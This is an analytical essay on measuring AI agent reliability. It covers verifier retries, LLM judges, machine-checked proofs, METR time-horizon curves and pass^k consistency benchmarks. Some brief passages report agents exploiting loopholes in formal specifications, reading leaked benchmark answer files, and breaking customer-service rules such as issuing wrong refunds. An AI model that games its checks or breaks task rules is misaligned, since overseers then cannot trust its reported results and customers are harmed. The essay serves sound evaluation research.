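On the first attempt, the verifier cuts the share of invoices that take effect with errors from 10% to 1%. Retries don't lower that share further, but they reduce the clerk's work. Without them, the clerk would have to handle the 9% of invoices that the verifier rejected.

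Retries let more wrong outputs through if the model's errors are systematic. The blind-spot model always fails on the same tenth of invoices. With one attempt, its results are the same as in the first row of the table, but each retry on one of those invoices gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong output. If the verifier judges every attempt afresh, wrong outputs take effect on 2.7% of invoices with three attempts, 6.5% with ten and 10% with no limit, which is the same rate as with no verifier. An office that doesn't know which kind of errors its model makes would be safer sending an invoice to a person after one or two rejections.

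Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this limit and measured it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the problems' original tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so most of the later attempts were on hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to have passed by luck.

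They then assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if compute was free. When the harm was great enough, the best number of attempts was zero. They also found that some weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed the tests were wrong.

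A fixed set of tests also catches a smaller share of errors as the model improves. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that accepted programs from stronger models are wrong less often, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. For example, if a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs, 17% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs, only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

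The errors that a better model still makes tend to be the ones that the tests don't cover. Predictions about later nines will therefore tend to be too optimistic if they multiply a new model's error rate by the share of errors that the tests missed last year. When the tests miss 31% of errors, they add only half a nine.

Language models can also act as verifiers, and one way to spend more compute on verification is to collect more verdicts from them. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight models on answers written by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, one judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts changed these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%. Nine times as much checking made no useful difference because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, the hard science test,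 the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, and nine verdicts improved the final success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. These judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are less useful than the mechanism, which is that more verdicts help only if most judges reject most wrong answers.

A judge is especially likely to miss mistakes that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

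Verifiers also reject correct answers. When Iyengar used a model to check single attempts at fixing software bugs, the share of bugs fixed fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected many correct fixes and the system had no second attempt. If a person handles the rejected cases, these mistaken rejections add work but not errors.

The simplest verifier to use is the model that wrote the answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to recheck their wrong answers to school word problems. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model that scored 94%, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5, which scored 66%, corrected 45 of 168 (27%). Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that resist correction. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors. GSM8K, the source of the problems, also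 contains some faulty questions, so some of those "errors" may have been right answers that needed no change.

### Machine-checked proofs

Some verifiers almost never accept a wrong output. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the rules of logic. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as a verifier for which f is zero. The formula above then gives an error rate of zero among accepted outputs, however unreliable the model is. Accepted proofs from a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts are as trustworthy as those from a model that succeeds every time, though finding them takes more compute. If the checker wrongly rejects a valid proof, for instance because it runs out of time, the system can try again.

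AI systems now use this method on research problems. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous open problem in optimisation, and the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that it had passed the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians don't have to trust the model that wrote such a proof or follow every step. A bug in the checker could in principle cause it to accept an invalid proof, but the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs is small, and other programs can recheck the result.

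A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what was intended. Suppose a program is meant to sort a list, and the statement to be proved is that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list is in order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, if a theorem's assumptions accidentally contradict each other, a valid proof exists, but we learn nothing from it. More compute doesn't help with either problem, and a model that searches through thousands of attempts may be more likely to find such a loophole.

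Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, and one statement can cover any number of outputs. For example, once someone has confirmed that the definition of sorting is right, the company can accept every sorting program that comes with a valid proof. But a mistake in the definition is a systematic error that affects all those programs. For most office work, nobody can write a complete definition. A program can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, but not that the goods arrived.

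## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that fixes a program or analyses a dataset has to get many steps right, and often nobody can write a complete check of the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how often agents complete such tasks and how their success rate depends on task length.

Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this isn't how long the agent runs, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR calculates it as follows:

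1. It has a suite of 228 tasks in about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, and a program marks each result as a pass or a fail.
2. Professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages their successful times (using the geometric mean). For 29% of the tasks it has no valid human times and relies on an expert's estimate.
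3. Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results.

Alexander Barry, a statistician, describes the curve in a March 2026 note for METR. It is equivalent to

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate s is then

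H = h(1/s − 1)^(1/β).

For example, at s = 80%, 1/s − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and shorter if β is smaller.

The 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The long-run trend from 2019 was for the horizon to double every six to seven months, but recent estimates are closer to four months. The 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate from a much lower level. Barry's figures imply that it was about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, about a tenth of the model's 50% horizon.

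### Agents that outgrow the test

Estimates of the task length at which recent agents' success rate drops to 50% are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval is 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's suite has few long tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so when an agent succeeds at most of them, METR has little data for estimating where its success rate drops to 50%.

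A few tasks can change the measured horizon substantially. When Barry left out METR's 34 public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions.

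METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The debates about curves below all concern the earlier set of tasks.

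### From steps to hours

A time horizon can double even though an agent's accuracy on single steps hardly changes. The first section's formula from Sinha and colleagues, H = ln(s)/ln(p), gives the number of steps H that an agent with accuracy p per step can complete at success rate s. If each step corresponds to one minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours is 720 steps and requires a p of 99.904%. A 24-hour horizon requires 99.952%. On a test of single steps, the more accurate agent would make one fewer mistake in about 2,000 attempts, a difference few benchmarks could detect.

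If we replace steps with continuous time, we get the simplest survival curve,

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

An exponential success curve has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. On this curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour, whether it is the first or the tenth. Toby Ord originally proposed this curve as the default for AI agents.

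Real agents could do better or worse than the constant-hazard curve predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely in models that don't reason at length before answering. This affects the success rate only on tasks where the agent could have recovered, because on other tasks a single mistake already means failure. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes do better than the curve predicts.

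METR's results don't fit a constant hazard. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he gives up his earlier hypothesis because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to the same data. This is a standard curve for survival times, and we can write it as

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if the shape parameter k is 1, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. The estimate for the human testers was 0.37.

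For a given 50% horizon, a lower k raises the success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the success rate is 0.1% if k is 1, 6% if k is 0.6 and 20% if k is 0.37. Because a low k reduces success on short tasks, a system with a long 50% horizon can still have a very short 99% horizon.

### The 99% horizon of a 12-hour agent

The table applies the three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The logistic curve assumes that the agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the Weibull curve uses k = 0.6.

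| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 min | 1 min |
| Logistic | 2 h 24 min | 56 min | 3.5 min | 14 s |
| Weibull | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 37 s | under 1 s |

All three curves describe an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a day and a half. At 99% success, the feasible task shrinks to only ten minutes on the most optimistic curve, the constant hazard, and to about half a minute on the most pessimistic, the Weibull. Once errors are rare, each further tenfold cut in the error rate shortens the feasible task about tenfold under a constant hazard, 14-fold on this logistic curve and 46-fold on this Weibull curve.

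The gap between the logistic and Weibull results depends on the parameters. Here it is about sixfold at 99%, while Ord reports that Hamilton's fits differ 20-fold. If we choose k so that the Weibull curve matches the logistic curve's 80% horizon, its 99% horizon is 1 minute 46 seconds, half the logistic value. So the disagreement comes partly from how the curves fit the middle of the data and partly from their different shapes at the short end.

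It is unclear from the data which curve is right. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits slightly better, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the fit. He concludes that 99% horizons, which he considers necessary for much useful work, are "deeply uncertain".

### Failures on very short tasks

A logistic curve implies that an agent with a long horizon almost never fails on a very short task. But Barry found that agents sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures distort the whole curve.

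This happens because the fit penalises each result by −ln(q), where q is the probability the curve gave that result. A failure adds a penalty of 0.69 if the predicted success rate was 50%, but 9.2, about 13 times as much, if it was 99.99%. Such large penalties make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks and raises it on long ones. The 80% horizon then comes out too short and the 50% horizon too long.

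To show how much this matters, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. If we extend the two fitted curves to a 99% success rate, the horizon rises from about 19 seconds to around four minutes.

Barry also tried multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task fails 0.5% of the time. He took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, but he didn't consider the exact number carefully. This error floor is an assumption, and under it no task is short enough for a 99.9% success rate.

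The next table gives Opus 4.6's time horizons under four of Barry's fits. The 50% and 80% horizons follow from his published figures, and the last column extends each curve to 99%.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 h | 1 h 10 min | 19 s |
| Logistic with a 0.5% failure allowance | 11.2 h | 1 h 17 min | 11 s |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 1 h 8 min | 8 s |
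| Logistic with the same slope for every model | 8.4 h | 1 h 36 min | 2 min |

The four curves give 80% horizons within a factor of 1.4 of each other, but their 99% horizons differ by up to a factor of about 16. The curve with a shared slope gives the longest 99% horizon and also best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The other three predicted those results about equally well, so this check provides no evidence for or against a 0.5% floor.

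None of these values measures Opus 4.6 at 99%, and we shouldn't conclude that it is unreliable on everything that takes a person longer than a few seconds. Tasks that take people seconds differ in kind from those that take hours, so a few odd failures on the short tasks may be weak evidence of how it would do on a well-defined ten-minute job.

### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

All three curves treat human time as a measure of how hard a task is for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. It estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it and compared that with human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

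Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch changed the estimated 50% horizons mainly for models of the GPT-4 era, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincide. But it also means that, on tasks like METR's, cutting the typical job from 30 minutes to 2 would have done little to make an agent more reliable.

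Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates that METR's type of curve predicts from task length, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. METR gives a similar example for GPT-5, which has a horizon of just over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what looks like a 50% chance of success is therefore a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

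This offers another explanation for the declining hazard. METR records only whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, so Hamilton's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 1% an hour, and the other half are hard, with a constant hazard of 50% an hour. The average success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks, 45.6% on ten-hour tasks and 45.0% on eleven-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall from 20% in the first hour to 1.3% in the eleventh, even though the agent never becomes more reliable during a task. This happens because the agent fails nearly all of the long hard tasks, so almost all of its successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

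The difference affects whether people should split long tasks into shorter ones. If the hazard really falls during a task and k is 0.6, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task in one go would have only a 15% chance of completing twelve separate one-hour tasks, because each fresh start would bring back the high initial risk. If the apparent decline comes from a mixture of tasks, splitting a task by itself neither helps nor harms. In either case, splitting can still help if the system checks each piece or takes a vote on it, as in the million-step puzzle. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to record when each failed run went wrong.

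### How long is the 80% horizon?

Differences in difficulty also make it hard to agree even on the 80% horizon, which is much easier to estimate than the 99% one. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes two definitions: the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly picked task. Someone handing over a stream of work cares about the second.

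For example, suppose one in five one-hour tasks is so difficult that an agent always fails, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its success rate on a random one-hour task is then 64%. To get the average back to 80%, we have to give it much shorter tasks.

Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long because they described tasks of average difficulty.

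People who work with METR disagreed in the comments. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, including the unusually hard ones, so the curve already reflects them. Moss accepted that he was wrong to say METR measured success on the average task, but kept his estimates. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading models.

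The disagreement may be mainly due to errors in the human completion times. If METR estimates that a task takes 20 minutes but a person would need two hours, an agent that fails it seems to have failed a short task. Moss's model treats every such discrepancy as a real difference in difficulty. The METR statistician treated tasks with measured times separately from those with only an estimate, and used only the measured ones to calculate horizons. Barry found that 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so many tasks could be mislabelled. Correcting for these errors might raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, though he couldn't rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

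The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating human completion times as uncertain, and no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by more than 10%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two testers, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, a bias that remains untested.

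### Whether the later nines follow the trend

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the original method, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. METR still expects the true horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

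This is compatible with Ord's view that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain, because METR's expectation is about how fast the horizon grows, while Ord's view is about how long it is now. If any of the three curves keeps its shape, the horizon at every success rate stays a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so all the horizons double at the same rate. The 99% horizon could double every four months whether it is now 8 seconds or 2 minutes.

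Hamilton's finding that k barely changed as models improved supports METR's expectation. The similar growth of the 80% horizon is weaker evidence than it seems. As Kwa points out, METR's curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. Getting better at very hard tasks can even shorten an agent's 80% horizon, because it makes the fitted curve shallower.

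If the shape does stay the same, the error rate on a task of fixed length falls as the 50% horizon grows. On the logistic curve, the error rate on a short task is approximately (t/h)^β, where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, so it falls as a power law in h. Moss estimates that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. At that rate, cutting the error rate tenfold takes about 14 months with a constant hazard, 17 months on the logistic curve in the first table of this section and 24 months on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Agents that now complete 90% of some kind of task would reach 99.9% in roughly two and a half to four years.

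This would be a steady march of nines like the one Karpathy described, but that pattern is an assumption built into the curves. None of the three curves includes an error floor, so they can't be evidence against one. With Barry's allowance of 0.5%, the 99% horizon would keep growing, but the 99.9% horizon would stay at zero however capable the agents became. The trend is also measured against release dates, not compute. It combines the effects of larger training runs, better training methods and better tools, so it doesn't show how many nines more compute alone would add.

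### Work outside the test suite

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR compares its human testers to a new employee or a freelancer with no knowledge of the project. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Horizons also vary greatly between fields. Those for mathematics were similar to those on METR's tasks, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed, so a time horizon means little. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding and a broad set of workplace tasks as examples.

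*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also reports much shorter horizons, based on figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. Naam extrapolates METR's trend to get an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

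Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so it is not a METR measurement. It is also well above 16 hours, the length at which METR considers even its own 50% measurements unreliable. When he used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the gaps were smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

Impossible requests could account for some of the gap. If 15% of the requests in an office are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon at work would then correspond to its 94% horizon on a test with no such requests. On the logistic curve for the 12-hour agent, this shortens the horizon from 2 hours 24 minutes to about 30 minutes, so impossible requests at this rate would explain a factor of five in a 33-fold gap.

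## Whether agents succeed every time on the same task

An office that gives an agent the same job every day needs it to succeed every time, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it will. Pass^k ("pass hat k") measures this as the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share on which at least one of k runs succeeds. According to Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay in an online magazine, the custom of reporting pass^k began in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

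If an agent succeeds on task i with probability p_i and the runs are independent, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all tasks, and pass^k is the average of p_i^k. The three agents in this table all have an average accuracy of 80%.

| Agent | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 60% of the time on the rest | 99.5% | 54% |
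| Always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% |

For an agent with average accuracy A, pass^k ranges from A^k, when the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, to A, when it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others.

### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a Princeton team, ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in the roughly two years up to May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the bookings database in the right state.

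Rabanser and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which is how often an agent succeeds, from reliability, which they break down into twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency.** They ran each task five times and compared the results, the agent's actions and the cost.
- **Robustness.** They reworded each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations, changed the format of the data, and simulated faults such as time-outs in 20% of tool calls.
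- **Predictability.** After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
- **Safety.** GPT-4o read the transcripts and looked for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

The most relevant metric is outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains that the formula in the first preprint wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The preprint's consistency scores of 30% to 75% were therefore too low. The team also closed several leaks in GAIA that had let agents open a file containing the answers or find copies of the benchmark online.

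The next table shows the corrected results for an early small model and two recent ones. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test.

| Metric | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), τ-bench | GPT-5.2 (December 2025), τ-bench | GPT-5.5 (April 2026), τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
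|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Runs without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

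Consistency has hardly improved on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 is far less consistent than Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, so they vary more between runs.

**Robustness to rewording** is accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals. It varied widely, but GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks. Most agents had near-perfect scores for handling faults, but that test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so an error reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls.

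**Calibration** measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. GPT-5.5's score of 0.89 means the two differed by 11 percentage points on average. **Discrimination** is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is what chance would give. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish successes from failures.

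Calibration improved greatly on both benchmarks. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate of the 15 agents (79.2%) had the lowest discrimination (0.57).

Discrimination is the more useful of the two for deciding which cases to pass to a person. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and its confidence scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures. If a person takes over the half of the cases where the agent is least confident, the error rate on the other half falls from 20% to about 10% if discrimination is 0.72, but only to about 17% if it is 0.57.

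**Rule violations** on τ-bench became much rarer, falling from 64% of runs for Claude 3 Haiku to about 6% for GPT-5.5. Arachne reports 12% for Claude Opus 4.7. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. These counts rely on GPT-4o's judgement, and GPT-4o is older and weaker than most of the agents it checked.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in accuracy. Their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.84 for GPT-5.5, while average accuracy over the two benchmarks rose from 17% to 71%.

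Part of this difference comes from how the score is calculated. Outcome consistency is as high for an agent that always fails as for one that always succeeds, so a very weak agent tends to score high. The score also depends on accuracy, although the metrics are meant to be independent of it. An agent with accuracy A can't score below (2A − 1)^2. This minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA and 0.07 for GPT-5.5, so the weaker model's higher score doesn't show that it is more consistent on tasks it can do. The most and least accurate agents on GAIA both scored 0.84.

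Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Two-thirds of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. Those similarities matter to an auditor or someone setting a budget, but scoring them penalises an agent that reaches the right result by different routes.

The published τ-bench scores are enough to narrow down how many tasks each agent completed on every run. The accuracy and consistency figures for all three agents match three runs of each of the 26 tasks to three decimal places, but they don't match the five runs the paper describes. With three runs, a task with mixed results has a consistency score of 1/9, so the overall consistency score determines how many tasks had mixed results. Accuracy then narrows down how many of the remaining tasks the agent completed every time.

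| Agent | Tasks with three successes | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The share of tasks that agents completed on all three attempts (pass^3) rose from at most 12% to about 70%, even though outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83. Pass^3 rose mainly because agents had been failing most of the tasks on every attempt and no longer did.

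The same is true on GAIA. If A is accuracy, C is outcome consistency and K is the number of runs per task, then

pass^2 = A − K(1 − C)/(4(K − 1)).

The chance that two runs of the same GAIA task both succeed was 7% to 8% for Claude 3 Haiku, 17% to 20% for GPT-5.2 and 48% to 50% for GPT-5.5, whether estimated from three runs or five.

Rabanser and colleagues are right, more narrowly, that erratic failures make up a growing share of those that remain, because the number of τ-bench tasks with mixed results barely fell. Erratic failures account for 8 to 14 of Claude 3 Haiku's 62 failed runs and 7 to 10 of GPT-5.5's 16. Some of the variation between runs may come from the simulated customer, which doesn't write the same messages every time. With 26 tasks, a difference of one or two tasks could also be due to chance.

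Faulty answer keys are a smaller problem in the final results, because Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks after other researchers found errors in them. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling. A wrong key also makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. In an older version of the results, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration of 0.68 on all 50 tasks, while the page for the 26 sound tasks gives 67.7% and 0.81.

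### The authors' doubts and the later nines

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons why they could be wrong.

First, their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Judging by the arithmetic above, this probably matters a good deal.

Second, reliability in their sense might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. An office might accept a 1% failure rate even if it can't predict which cases will fail. They disagree, at least for agents that act alone where the stakes are high. They think those agents would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate, and they don't believe agents based on language models are on track for that.

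Third, reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. Karpathy expects the same in his "march of nines", and neither he nor they offer measurements to support it.

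The experiments can't show whether agents are on track for 99.9% reliability, because no agent averaged more than 80% over the two benchmarks. Extrapolating from past progress gives very different estimates depending on which models are compared. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the error rate on τ-bench fell from 79.5% to 20.5% in 25 months, and at that pace it would take another eight years to reach 0.1%. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, it fell from 39.7% to 20.5% in just over four months, and at that pace it would take about three years. Both estimates assume that the error rate keeps falling by the same factor each month and never levels off.

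Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would automatically be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that point and that developers will keep moving on to harder tasks. The argument about harder tasks is about benchmarks, so an office whose invoices don't get harder would benefit from each improvement in accuracy.

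### Other repeated tests from 2026

Arachne lists ten recent benchmarks to support the view that agents are unreliable and will probably remain so. Most report only single-run success rates, which can show that a task is hard but not whether an agent's results vary. In τ-bench Banking, a newer test with a large collection of bank documents, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37% of tasks in a single run and on about 21% in all four runs. On CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants for cars, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 58% of tasks in all three runs.

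Arachne also reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scores 78% on TaxBench, a test of tax work, in one run and 29% when it must succeed in all five runs. Since 0.78^5 is about 0.29, someone may have calculated the second figure from the first by assuming the same chance of success on every task. If so, 29% probably understates how often the model succeeds in all five runs.

Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, runs a larger test on private business tasks. The test checks the final state of a database and counts a task as solved only if all five runs succeed, a measure called pass^5. Toloka (2026) chose this measure because an agent that fails one customer in five is already a problem for a business. In July, Toloka's *Kimi K3 solves the task once not five times in a row* covered 40 models and 834 tasks. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on a public index of agents' abilities but 19th on Toloka's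 test, with a pass^5 of 33.4%.

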